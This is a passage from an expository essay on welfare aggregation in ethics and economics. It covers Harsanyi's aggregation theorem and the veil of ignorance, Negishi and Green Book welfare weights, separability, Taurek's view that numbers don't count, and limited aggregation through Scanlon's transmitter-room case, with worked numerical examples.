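One could also try to avoid comparing welfare between groups. Nebel describes a method, based on an earlier proposal by Christian List, that gives each group its own special level and ranks futures by how many groups exceed theirs, with one group's preference breaking ties. No group is a dictator in Arrow's sense, because the count can override any group's preference. The method doesn't require anyone to judge that B is better off than C, just as we can count the objects hotter than boiling water and the objects heavier than a kilogram without comparing heat with weight. But the outcome depends on the levels chosen. With levels of 45 for A, 20 for B and 30 for C, Y and Z each put two groups above their levels, and A's preference then ranks Y first. If A's level is raised to 50, Z ranks first. It is hard to justify one set of levels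 over another without asking what counts as a comparable achievement for each group.

### Groups that a choice does not affect

Separability means that those whose existence and welfare are the same in two futures do not affect which is better. The utilitarian and prioritarian sums meet this condition, since an unaffected group adds the same amount to both totals. Leximin meets it too, but only because of its tie-breaks. If a fourth group had zero welfare in X, Y and Z, judging by the worst-off group alone would make all three futures equally good. Leximin would then compare the next-worst-off groups and still rank Z best.

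Some egalitarian methods violate separability. One, the generalised Gini, weights each group's welfare by its place in the order from worst off to best off. Suppose two living groups can have 10 and 40 in one future, or 20 and 22 in another. A third group lived and died long ago, so its welfare is the same in both. We multiply the welfare of the worst-off group by 3, the middle one by 2 and the best-off by 1, and add the results. If the ancient group had a welfare of 0, the futures score 60 and 62, and the more equal one is better. If it had 100, they score 210 and 204, and the less equal one is better. The choice between policies for the living would therefore depend on how well people lived thousands of years ago.

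Fleurbaey also uses past generations to illustrate what dropping separability involves, but he thinks dropping it may be worthwhile. He describes a result in which separability, the Pareto principle and a preference for transfers from the better off to the worse off together imply absolute priority for the worst-off. The result applies to people who have several kinds of goods and different preferences about them. Dropping separability avoids this extreme conclusion by allowing the aversion to inequality to depend on the whole population's profile. But he thinks we would then have to evaluate the whole human population for every policy, and he sees no clear reason to stop at humans. An egalitarian might add that inequality is a relation between groups, so it is unsurprising if the position of an unaffected group matters.

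Medical triage offers a practical reason to let the overall level of welfare affect how much priority the worst off receive. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in a disaster they switch to saving as many lives as possible. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) shows that a simple threshold for switching between the two policies can be self-contradictory. Suppose a hospital in crisis has only one ventilator. Giving it to the patient most likely to survive raises average survival enough that the crisis policy no longer applies. But the normal policy gives it to the sicker patient, which lowers overall welfare back to the crisis level.

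They avoid the contradiction with a formula that determines overall welfare and the weight on the worst-off together. In one version, welfare ranges from 0 to 1, and overall welfare is the average divided by (1 + average − minimum). If we divide the numbers in the example by 100, the scores are 0.298 for X, 0.289 for Y and 0.234 for Z. Now add three more groups that have a welfare of 1 in every future. The average rises, the formula gives more weight to the worst-off, and Z comes first with 0.428, against 0.420 for Y and 0.418 for X. The ranking changes even though the added groups are equally well off in every future. Defenders of triage intend this result, since they hold that a better-off world can give priority to its worst-off members, but defenders of separability consider it a reason to reject the formula.

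### Weights in climate models and public spending

Governments and their advisers compare welfare between groups whenever they estimate the best policy for a mixed population. Some climate models divide the world into regions and calculate the carbon price that maximises the sum of the regions' welfare over time. Because these models assume that each extra dollar of consumption adds less welfare than the last, maximising an unweighted sum would mean moving income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal. Many modellers considered such transfers politically unrealistic and also wanted one carbon price for all regions, so they multiplied each region's welfare by a Negishi weight, named after the economist Takashi Negishi.

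A region's Negishi weight is inversely proportional to the welfare it gets from an extra dollar. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes the usual procedure. Modellers first run the model without weights and without trade or transfers between regions. They calculate how much welfare an extra dollar would add in each region and period, set the weights so that a dollar counts the same in every region within a period, and run the model again. If welfare is the logarithm of consumption, a common choice, an extra dollar adds 1/40,000 where each person consumes $40,000 a year and 1/2,000 where each person consumes $2,000. The rich region's weight is therefore 20 times the poor region's.

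Modellers can use the weights to predict what markets would do, without making an ethical judgement, because Negishi proved in 1960 that maximising a suitably weighted sum gives the outcome of a competitive market. That defence fails once anyone presents the result as the best policy for the world. Stanton also finds the method inconsistent, because the same models count a dollar for less when it goes to a richer future generation but not when it goes to a richer region today.

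Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, measured how welfare weights affect the best carbon price, using RICE, a regional climate model that normally uses Negishi weights. Lang compares Negishi weighting to a vote for each dollar, and equal weighting, approximately, to a vote for each person. Giving everyone's welfare equal weight, while still ruling out transfers between regions, raised the best uniform carbon price for 2025 by about 15%. When prices could differ between regions, rich regions paid more, poor regions paid less, and total emissions were 21% lower than with Negishi weights. In theory, equal weighting could raise or lower the uniform price, because poor countries bear some of the cost of cutting emissions as well as much of the damage from climate change. Africa accounts for most of the increase in the uniform price. It has the highest damages and the fastest-growing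 population in the model, and its preferred carbon price is more than twice that of the United States.

Distributional weights in government appraisal apply to money, not welfare, and count a pound for more when it goes to a poorer household. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising public spending, calculates a group's weight by dividing the national median income by the group's median income and raising the result to the power of 1.3. It adjusts both incomes for household size and make-up. A pound for a group with half the national median income counts as about £2.46, and a pound for a group with twice the median counts as about 41p. This weighting is utilitarian because it treats everyone's welfare as equally important and corrects only for how much welfare a pound buys.

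The figure of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer, based on international evidence. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting assumes 1.0 for essentially the same quantity when it compares people now with richer people in the future, and cites published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 give the poorer group weights of 2, 2.46 and 2.83. All three weights assume that people on the same adjusted income get the same benefit from an extra pound, the kind of comparison Robbins thought had no scientific basis. Officials who use the weights must also show the unweighted figures.

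Even so, official policy work rarely uses distributional weights anywhere in the world, according to *Distribution Incidence Research* (Batley, 2026), a report for the UK Department for Transport. The report finds the case for the weights persuasive but the practical obstacles serious. Few transport models separate travellers by income, and the available income data are too coarse for most models. The people who gain at first also may not keep the benefit. For example, a faster train can push up rents along the line, which passes some of low-paid commuters' gains to their landlords.

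## Harsanyi's argument for adding up welfare

Even if we can compare welfare between groups, we still have to choose between the sum, the sum of square roots and leximin, which pick different futures. Bergson had left the form of a social welfare function to each person's value judgements. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi argued that the choice is much narrower, because anyone who ranks gambles consistently and never goes against what all the groups agree on has to use a weighted sum.

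### Expected utility

The argument is about gambles between futures, such as a coin toss that leads to X on heads and Y on tails. Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944, places three conditions on a ranking of gambles:

- Ordering: the ranking is transitive and complete.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
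- Independence: replacing one of the prizes in a gamble with a better one makes the gamble better. (Arrow's condition with a similar name is unrelated.)

If a group's ranking meets these conditions, we can give each future a number, called its utility, so that the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For group A, we might set the utility of X at 100 and that of Z at 16. If A finds Y exactly as good as a 39% chance of X and a 61% chance of Z, the utility of Y is about 49. The numbers for X and Z are arbitrary, but once we have chosen them, A's ranking of gambles fixes the rest. For now, suppose that all the numbers for X, Y and Z are utilities of this kind.

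People's actual choices often violate independence. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, therefore follows the philosopher John Broome and applies the theory to which gambles are better for a person, regardless of which they prefer. This version also suits animals, which have no preferences between whole futures.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- Each group's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory.
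- The overall ranking of gambles, which takes every group into account, obeys it too.
- The overall ranking respects unanimity. It follows the Pareto principle for gambles as well as futures, and if every group finds two gambles equally good, they are equally good overall.

The conclusion is that overall utility is a weighted sum of the groups' utilities, p·a + q·b + r·c, where the weights p, q and r are all positive. The sum may also include a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

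A fair coin toss between X, which is (100, 1, 25), and Y, which is (49, 64, 4), shows why. The expected utilities are 74.5 for A, 32.5 for B and 14.5 for C. If a future H gives the groups those amounts for certain, every group finds H and the coin toss equally good, so they must be equally good overall. Under expected utility theory, the toss has an overall utility halfway between those of X and Y, so H must too. The same reasoning applies to other odds and other pairs of futures. Overall utility therefore changes in a straight line as we move from one profile to another, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) has that property.

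The plain sum passes this test, because H has a total of 121.5, halfway between 126 and 117. The sum of square roots fails because it ranks H above both X and Y, with about 18.1 for H, 16 for X and 17 for Y. A toss between X and Y can't be better than both. Leximin fails in the same way, since the worst-off group has 14.5 in H, 1 in X and 4 in Y.

We can accept the theorem and still care about income inequality. Suppose each group's utility is the square root of its income. Each group is then indifferent between an income of 25 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. If the groups have equal weights, giving two groups 25 each is as good overall as giving one 100 and the other nothing. Society's aversion to income inequality therefore has to match the groups' aversion to risk. Fleurbaey objects that someone might reasonably care more about inequality than people care about risk.

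The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. If all three are 1, X comes first. Doubling B's weight puts Y first, with 181 against 127 for X and 102 for Z. Giving C a weight of 6 and the others 1 puts Z first, with 257 against 251 for X and 137 for Y.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had published a different argument in 1953. In it, an observer has to rank the futures without knowing which group they will belong to, with an equal chance of being in each. An observer who follows expected utility theory will compare the averages, which are 42 for X, 39 for Y and about 26 for Z. Since the same groups exist in all three futures, ranking the futures by average gives the same order as ranking them by total. The economist William Vickrey had made a similar proposal in 1945.

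The American philosopher John Rawls later named this device the veil of ignorance, but reached a different conclusion. He thought people behind the veil would judge each future by its worst-off position, which in the example means choosing Z. Rawls's choosers know so little that they can't assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy, while Harsanyi's observer gives each position the same probability. Harsanyi objected that Rawls's rule is far too cautious, because someone who followed it would take 16 for certain over a gamble with a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 15.

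Thomas accepts that it is unclear how to choose when we have no probabilities. But whoever designs the thought experiment decides how ignorant the chooser is. Without an independent reason to think that moral judgement corresponds to a particular kind of ignorance, we can assess Rawls's rule only by its results, which Thomas finds implausible.

Harsanyi's version also needs such a reason, and it isn't obvious whose tastes and attitudes to risk the observer should have. The decision theorist Philippe Mongin examined versions of the argument in which the formula is a sum that depends on the observer, so two impartial observers could rank the same futures differently.

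### Tossing a coin for an island

Thomas, drawing on joint work with David McCarthy and Kalle Mikkola, offers an argument for the veil that avoids these problems by talking only about what is better for each group. Suppose two groups of equal size need the same island and can't share it. The group that gets it will have a welfare of 36, and the other will have 4. In another future, neither group gets the island and both have 18. Thomas's argument has three steps:

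- Giving the island to A outright is as good as tossing a coin for it. Either way one group ends up with 36 and the other with 4, and it doesn't matter which.
- Tossing a coin for it is as good as a toss that gives both groups 36 on heads and both 4 on tails. Each group has an even chance of 36 or 4 in both tosses.
- When the groups are certain to share the same fate, a gamble is better overall exactly when it is better for each of them.

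If expected utility theory holds for each group, an even chance of 36 or 4 is better for that group than 18 for certain, because its expected value is 20. Giving A the island is therefore better than leaving both groups with 18. The same steps work for any number of groups and give the same ranking of futures as Harsanyi's observer. Unlike the aggregation theorem, the argument doesn't assume that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. It does assume that we can compare gambles that no real coin toss could produce.

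In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the American economist Peter Diamond objected to the step from an outright gift to a coin toss. If two people have equal claims to something indivisible, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. Harsanyi's theorem rules out this preference, because independence implies that if (36, 4) and (4, 36) are equally good overall, a toss between them is no better than either.

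Thomas replies by supposing that the toss slightly lowers each group's welfare, say by 1. If the toss is better, it should still be better when this loss is small enough. But the result will then be either (35, 3) or (3, 35), and both are worse than (36, 4), given that it doesn't matter which group has which welfare level. Someone who prefers the toss is therefore choosing an option that is certain to have a worse outcome. Diamond's supporters can answer that the outcome includes more than welfare levels, because the losing group had a fair chance. This view is consistent, but it makes fairness a separate value that can outweigh welfare. If being denied a chance makes B's life worse, B's number should already include that loss.

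Fleurbaey raises a related objection to judging a policy only by the chances it gives each group. A planner who did this would let the groups gamble and then want to redistribute the prizes, because the planner always considers only the chances people have from then on.

The economist Roger Myerson raised a problem in 1981 for treating the two coin tosses as equally good:

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
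| One group wins | A 36, B 4 | A 4, B 36 |
| Both win or both lose | A 36, B 36 | A 4, B 4 |

Each group has the same chances in both tosses, so Harsanyi's unanimity premise implies that they are equally good. But an egalitarian will prefer the shared toss, because it guarantees equality while the other guarantees a large gap. Thomas again imagines a small fee. If both groups pay 1 to take part in the shared toss, each has an even chance of 35 or 3 instead of 36 or 4. An egalitarian who still prefers the shared toss is choosing a worse gamble for each group.

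This reply is less convincing than the one to Diamond, because the groups agree only while neither knows which of them will lose. Fleurbaey points out that a gamble can be risky for each individual without being risky for society. In the toss with one winner, we already know that one group will end up with 36 and the other with 4. He thinks it is more respectful to rely on what people will want once they know the outcome. He would therefore require the overall ranking to follow unanimous preferences about gambles only when no outcome is unequal.

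One of Fleurbaey's proposals is to replace each outcome with the equal distribution that would be just as good, and then take the expected value. If we use square roots to judge inequality, (36, 4) is as good as 16 for each group. The toss with one winner is then worth 16, and the shared toss is worth 20. The overall ranking still obeys expected utility theory, but it can favor an option that both groups expect to be worse for them. For example, it ranks 18 for certain above the toss with one winner, although each group expects 20 from the toss. The ranking also violates separability, and simple versions of it ignore the kind of fairness that concerned Diamond.

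The disagreement matters for health insurance. Suppose illness makes people worse off and also reduces how much they benefit from extra money. While they are still healthy, people may all prefer less insurance, because money would do them more good if they stayed well. Fleurbaey notes that judging by people's prospects favours cutting back the insurance, but judging by how their lives turn out does not, since the sick end up worst off.

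Prioritarians can accept both of Thomas's claims about coin tosses but reject the claim about shared fates. They may rank 18 for each group above the shared toss, because the square root of 18 is about 4.2 and the average of the square roots of 36 and 4 is 4. But both groups are certain to be equally well off either way, and the toss is better for each of them, so it is hard to say for whose sake we should reject it.

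### When agreement is misleading

So far everyone has agreed on the probabilities. When they disagree, unanimity can mislead, as it did with the two duellists. Suppose two groups are considering a war in which the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 12. Each is 90% sure it will win, so each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8. Both prefer war to peace, so the unanimity premise implies that war is better overall, even though it lowers total welfare by 2 whoever wins.

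People can agree on a conclusion for conflicting reasons, which Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls spurious unanimity. In his example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. Others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside observer no reason to build the bridge, because the observer can't accept both sets of reasons.

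Differing beliefs also undermine the theorem itself. In 1995 Mongin proved that if groups differ enough in both their beliefs and their utilities, no overall ranking can satisfy expected utility theory and fully respect unanimity. If the ranking only has to match the strict preferences that all groups share, it must still take either its probabilities or its utilities from a single group.

Mongin considers counting unanimity only when the groups agree about both probabilities and utilities. This removes the contradiction, but even shared beliefs can mislead. Suppose an urn contains 99 black balls and 1 white one. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back. An observer asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is likely to be even. Someone who has drawn the white ball will say no, since the other person has almost certainly drawn a black one. If both say no, the observer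 can work out that both drew white and should conclude that the total is even, although both people reasoned well from what they knew.

These cases are a strong objection to relying on unanimous support for a war or a bridge. They are a weaker objection to Harsanyi's argument about X, Y and Z, which needs only gambles whose odds everyone agrees on, such as tosses of a fair coin. Mongin thinks that agreement can be spurious even when nothing is uncertain. Two groups may both support the bridge knowing that it will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable, though one wants only the first effect and the other only the second. But this is an objection to deferring to people's preferences. Mongin treats the claim that a future is better if it gives everyone more welfare as a separate principle that deserves to be taken seriously.

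### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Sen raised a different objection, which John Weymark developed in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). The theorem adds up utilities, which represent how each group ranks gambles, but its premises don't show that these utilities are the same as the welfare utilitarians want to add up.

Suppose the original numbers for X, Y and Z measure welfare, but the groups are cautious about gambles, so each group's utility is the square root of its welfare. Group A's utilities are then 10, 7 and 4. With equal weights, the theorem gives the prioritarian ranking from the previous section, with Y first, even though all of Harsanyi's premises hold. Sen concluded that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only a sum of some numbers. Weymark added that even the sum is optional, because other numbers can represent the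 same preferences. If we used the squares of the utilities, for example, overall utility would no longer be a simple sum.

Harsanyi could not see what Sen would gain by using one set of numbers to choose policies and refusing to call them welfare, which he described as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends him by arguing that the word "welfare" used to be too vague for Sen's question to have an answer. She compares it to asking whether a box that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide, which depends on whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Earlier utilitarians could say which of two lives was better, but they had not settled what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another. Harsanyi was therefore free to settle it by using gambles. Greaves thinks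 he chose well, because how we rank gambles reflects how much each improvement matters.

On this view, a utilitarian who adds up utilities and a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of welfare may be describing the same ranking in different words. Both put Y first in the example. But Greaves accepts that Sen and Weymark would be right if "welfare" definitely referred to something we could measure without gambles. A hedonist who believes in countable units of pleasure will think it does.

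In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) try to meet the objection without changing what "welfare" means. They start with a utilitarian who already has independent measures of welfare and adds them up when nothing is uncertain. They assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to gambles while obeying expected utility theory and respecting unanimity. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must follow a weighted sum of the groups' utilities. But for futures without risk, it also follows the sum of their welfare. If the groups' welfare can vary independently, both can be true only if each group's utility rises in a straight line with its welfare. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must then rank futures by a weighted sum of welfare.

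The island example shows how much this assumption rules out. If each group's utility is the square root of its welfare, both groups prefer 18 for certain to a coin toss for the island. A utilitarian prefers the toss, because total welfare will be 40 however the coin lands, compared with 36. This utilitarian can't respect unanimity about gambles, so the assumption fails. Fleurbaey and Mongin think it would be inconsistent for Harsanyi to reject the assumption, and they know of no other utilitarian theorist who would call it irrelevant to utilitarianism. They accept that someone who finds expected utility theory or the unanimity condition unconvincing might reject it. Greaves disagrees more fundamentally because she doubts that there are any independent welfare numbers for the utilitarian to start from.

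Neither reply shows that the weights are equal, as Greaves acknowledges, and as Fleurbaey and Mongin do too. Thomas explains that the weights must be equal if we add anonymity, the requirement that swapping the fortunes of two groups leaves the overall ranking unchanged. But to apply anonymity, we have to know when a life in group B is exactly as good as a life in group A. We can't learn this from the groups' rankings of gambles, which is Robbins's problem again. An impartial observer needs the same information to decide whether an even chance of being in A or B is a good bet.

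## Large losses to a few against small gains to many

Adding up welfare favours future X over Y because groups A and C together gain more from X than group B loses. B can object that it gets none of that gain.

Rawls turned this complaint into a general objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he wrote that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. Nozick agreed. He thought that talk of sacrificing someone for the good of society was misleading, because society is not a being that gains from its own sacrifices. There are only different people, each with one life. The argument from the separateness of persons runs roughly as follows:

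1. A person can reasonably accept a loss, such as a painful operation, for the sake of a larger gain, because the gain makes up for the loss to that same person.
2. When one person bears the loss and others get the gain, nothing makes up for the loss to the person who bears it.
3. A larger gain justifies a loss only if it makes up for the loss to the person who bears it.
4. Therefore, larger gains to other people don't justify imposing a loss on someone.

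Utilitarians deny premise 3. They accept that B gets no compensation in X, but they think a unit of welfare matters equally whoever has it. Rawls suspected them of treating society as one big person, but Harsanyi's aggregation theorem yields a weighted sum of individual utilities without that assumption.

Premise 3 is also too strong for most of their critics. It would forbid taking a pound from a millionaire to save a stranger's life, and Rawls himself favoured improving the worst-off position at the expense of people who get nothing back. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel developed the weaker idea of comparing people's claims one pair at a time instead of combining them. In the choice between X and Y, B stands to lose 63, A 51 and C 21. B has the largest single claim, so this method favours Y.

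### The transmitter room

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known test case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on the arm of a man named Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. He is getting extremely painful shocks, and we can't free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The station is broadcasting a World Cup match that won't finish for an hour, and Jones's injury won't get worse if we wait. Scanlon thought we should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching.

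Suppose that Jones's agony counts as −1,000 and each viewer's annoyance at the interruption as −0.01. The two sides balance at 100,000 viewers, and above that number total welfare is higher if Jones is left where he is. With 100 million viewers the annoyance adds up to −1,000,000, which would outweigh the agony of even 900 people trapped in the same way. Prioritarian weights only move the threshold. If a unit of welfare counts a hundred times as much for Jones as for a viewer, the threshold rises to 10 million viewers.

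Utilitarians can reply that our intuitions about large numbers are unreliable. Patrick Wu, in *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, finds this reply appealing. We picture much the same thing whether we try to imagine a trillion grains of sand or a googol of them (a 1 followed by 100 zeros), so we may fail to notice how much a vast number of small annoyances adds up to. But Wu also finds the opposite view appealing, that what happens to separate people doesn't add up at all.

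### Refusing to count

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, the American philosopher John Taurek (1977) defended that view even when lives are at stake. Suppose we can save either one person or five others. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six the same chance. He answered the objection that five deaths are worse than one by asking whom they are worse for, since each of the six stands to lose only their own life.

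Wu supports this with a comparison from Taurek's posthumously published work. Sprinting ability doesn't add up across people the way weight does. If two runners take 19 and 20 seconds over a hundred metres, there is no sensible way to combine their abilities and compare the result with Usain Bolt's. Wu thinks the moral importance of what happens to someone depends on that person's point of view. Curiosity and surprise also depend on a person's point of view, and they don't seem to add up either. The comparison is suggestive at best. Wu admits that a thousand deaths can seem disastrous when one does not, which is some evidence that deaths do add up.

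Taurek can't hold that saving the one and saving the five are equally good. If they were, any improvement to one option would make it better than the other, yet he would still toss a coin if a sixth person could be saved along with the five. So the rescues must be incomparable, and a rescuer who swaps freely between incomparable options could end up saving five people instead of six. *Don't Count on Taurek* also argues that his view leads to inconsistent choices. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* allows a coin toss but holds that the numbers matter. If the groups have 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 members, the value of giving everyone a chance may outweigh the value of saving one more life.

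### Limited aggregation

Many philosophers want to rescue Jones but still let numbers count in other cases. Limited aggregation allows us to add up many smaller claims against a large one, but only if they are close enough to it in size. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) sets out a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. We first discard any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing against it. We then add up the remaining claims for each option and choose the option with the larger total.

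Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, judges whether a smaller harm is close enough to a larger one to be weighed against it by asking what a person could permissibly do for themselves. If you are about to become paraplegic and can save either your legs or a stranger's life, you may save your legs, though it would be admirable to save the stranger. Paraplegia can therefore be weighed against death, and enough cases of it outweigh one death. You may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches outweighs a death. Presumably you may not leave Jones in agony to watch football either, in which case we can ignore the viewers' claims.

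Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Only 4% thought, as utilitarians do, that enough of either could, and 31% thought that neither could. The sample is unrepresentative, as Voorhoeve says, and people interested in this debate were probably more likely to answer.

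He also cites a public outcry in Oregon. In 1990 officials there ranked treatments for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, by cost-effectiveness, and placed capping teeth above treating appendicitis, which can be fatal. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems everywhere treat minor ailments with money that could save lives, and few people protest. Voorhoeve replies that a minor ailment sometimes turns into a serious one. Taxpayers may also be willing to pay more for a system that covers their colds, in which case treating colds need not take money from anyone who is dying.

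Wu thinks the compromise is unstable. Suppose a googol people wait a few minutes for a show because the stage manager was chatting, and nobody's life is at stake. If the delay matters enormously, our intuitions about small harms are badly wrong, and we shouldn't rely on them in Jones's case. If it matters little, small harms don't add up even when nothing more serious is at stake. A defender could say that how much the delay matters depends on the alternatives. Wu finds that baffling, because we seem able to judge that a leak matters more than a wobbly table without knowing what either would cost to fix.

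The abstract of Mann's thesis, *The Relevance View* (2026), starts from the same two judgements about scarce resources, that weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one in some cases but not in others.

### Chains of smaller harms

The American philosophers Larry Temkin and Alastair Norcross have both examined a problem with connecting large harms to small ones through a series of steps. The series starts with one person in Jones's agony. It seems worse for two people to suffer something 10% milder, and worse again for four people to suffer something 10% milder than that. After 110 steps, about 10^33 people suffer a harm below 0.01, which is less than a viewer's annoyance. If "worse than" is transitive, this outcome is worse than Jones's agony.

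Norcross accepts that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Temkin takes seriously the possibility that "better than" isn't transitive. Anyone who rejects both ideas must hold that, at some point in the chain, no number of people suffering a slightly milder harm would be worse than one person suffering the harsher one. It's hard to see where that point could be.

Voorhoeve's principle produces a cycle with only three options. Suppose that 1,000 cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion lost fingers outweigh 1,000 cases of paraplegia, but a lost finger is irrelevant to a death. If we compare the options two at a time, we should prevent the paraplegia rather than the death, the lost fingers rather than the paraplegia, but the death rather than the lost fingers.

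If all three options are available, Voorhoeve's principle excludes the fingers from consideration and requires us to prevent the paraplegia. If we then learn that we can't save the dying person, the principle requires us to save the fingers instead. Critics find this perverse, because we weren't going to save the dying person anyway.

Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality works the same way. You may keep your spare room empty, though it would be admirable to offer it to an asylum seeker. If a friend you once promised to host then asks to stay, you may no longer keep the room empty, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker. Your friend's request changes what you may do even if your friend doesn't get the room.

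This is a reasonable defence of a rule for choosing whom to help. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, points out that we shouldn't expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive. But ranking futures requires judgements about which is better, and if those judgements form a cycle, none of the three futures is best. Voorhoeve can avoid the cycle by treating "save the fingers and let someone die" as a different option from "save the fingers when nobody is dying". The value of a future would then depend on which other futures were possible, a problem the Borda count also has.

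### Combining cases

Limited aggregation can also give conflicting verdicts about separate cases, because adding the same claims to both sides can reverse the result. Tomlin starts with a choice between saving one person from death and ten from severe impairment. Suppose a death counts for 95, a severe impairment for 10 and a mild one for 1.1. The ten win by 100 to 95. Suppose ten people with mild impairments are then added to each side, and that a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one but not to a death. If we compare each claim with the strongest one on the other side, the new claims count only on the dying person's side, which now wins by 106 to 100.

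In 2018 the philosopher Joe Horton argued that every version of limited aggregation faces a dilemma of this kind. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates it with four harms: death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. Two cases of each are as bad as one of the harm above it, and a claim is relevant to another up to two levels above. That gives these verdicts:

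| First side | Second side | Whom to save |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Second side |
| 100 paraplegias | 1,000 lost fingers | Second side |
| 1 death | 1,000 lost fingers | First side |
| 100 paraplegias | 5 lost limbs | First side |

Suppose we have to save everyone on the first side or everyone on the second. The first two rows suggest saving the second side, and the last two suggest saving the first, although the people are the same. Whichever side we choose, we go against two of our verdicts. A utilitarian avoids the conflict by rejecting the verdict in the third row. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the four harms, the fingers outweigh the death by 1,000 to 8, and the whole second side outweighs the first by 1,010 to 408.

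Hart would save the first side. Choosing the second would mean saving the dying person over 1,000 fingers at first, but not once 100 people facing paraplegia join the dying person's side and only 5 facing a lost limb join the other. Hart considers that indefensible, so he matches claims with the most similar claims on the other side. The lost limbs cancel against some of the paraplegias, and the fingers are irrelevant to the death, so nothing outweighs it. He adds that combining things often changes their value. For example, a football team with the better player in every position can lose to one whose players work well together.

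In Horton's own example, someone with long arms can press a button from each of two pairs at once, while someone with short arms has to press them one after the other. Horton argues that whom we ought to save could then depend on our arm span. Hart answers that if neither choice restricts the other, we should treat them separately, even if we press both buttons together. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, rejects the principles about successive choices that a related argument of Horton's relies on.

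A comparison of two complete futures combines every case. Somebody's whole life will usually depend on which future comes about, so on Hart's method small benefits would count only after other claims had matched or outweighed the largest claims. Limited aggregation would then give much less guidance on small gains in a ranking of futures than it does in a hospital.

### Prospects and outcomes

Defenders of limited aggregation must also decide whether claims depend on each person's prospects or on how things turn out. Suppose a million people have mild headaches, and curing each one is worth 0.01. A pill will cure them all, but it will also cause one of them, nobody knows who, agony as bad as Jones's, a loss of 1,000. Each person's expected loss from the agony is 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.001, so the pill improves everyone's prospects by 0.009. But in the outcome, one person suffers agony so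 that the others can be spared a headache, which limited aggregation forbids.

Judging by prospects also has a problem, because it can favor sparing one person over sparing five. Suppose we can either spare one known person this agony or protect a million people, five of whom, chosen at random, will otherwise suffer it. Each of the million has a claim worth only 0.005, half as much as a viewer's annoyance. If claims that small are irrelevant, we should help the one person and let the five suffer. Tomlin notes that the philosopher Michael Otsuka accepts this kind of verdict, refusing to add up many people's small risks of death against one person's certain serious harm.

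Fully specified futures involve no uncertainty, so only their outcomes can be judged. But anyone who judges by outcomes must reject the pill that everyone has reason to want, and so must give up Harsanyi's premise that the overall ranking follows unanimous preferences about gambles. Fleurbaey's proposal would allow them to reject the pill, because it follows unanimity only when no possible outcome leaves people unequally well off.

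### The two tyrannies

A transitive ranking would avoid the cycles that limited aggregation accepts. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) showed how hard it is to find one that protects people like Jones without giving absolute priority to the worst-off. Under the tyranny of aggregation, tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. Under the tyranny of non-aggregation, a tiny gain to the worst-off justifies substantial sacrifices by any number of well-off people.

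*Rank-discounting and population ethics* (2017) applies the dilemma to future generations. Suppose all generations would be equally well off, but the present one could make a sacrifice that gives every later generation the same benefit. Prioritarianism requires the sacrifice if there are enough later generations, even if each gains very little. Leximin never requires it, no matter how large the benefit is.

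A numerical version of the argument starts with one person at 10 and nine people at 100. To avoid both tyrannies, we accept two trades:

- We may lower the one person from 10 to 9 if that raises the other nine from 100 to 110.
- We may raise one of the worst-off people by 5 at a cost of 1 to each of the best-off, no matter how many of them there are, as long as the former is below 20 and the latter stay above 90.

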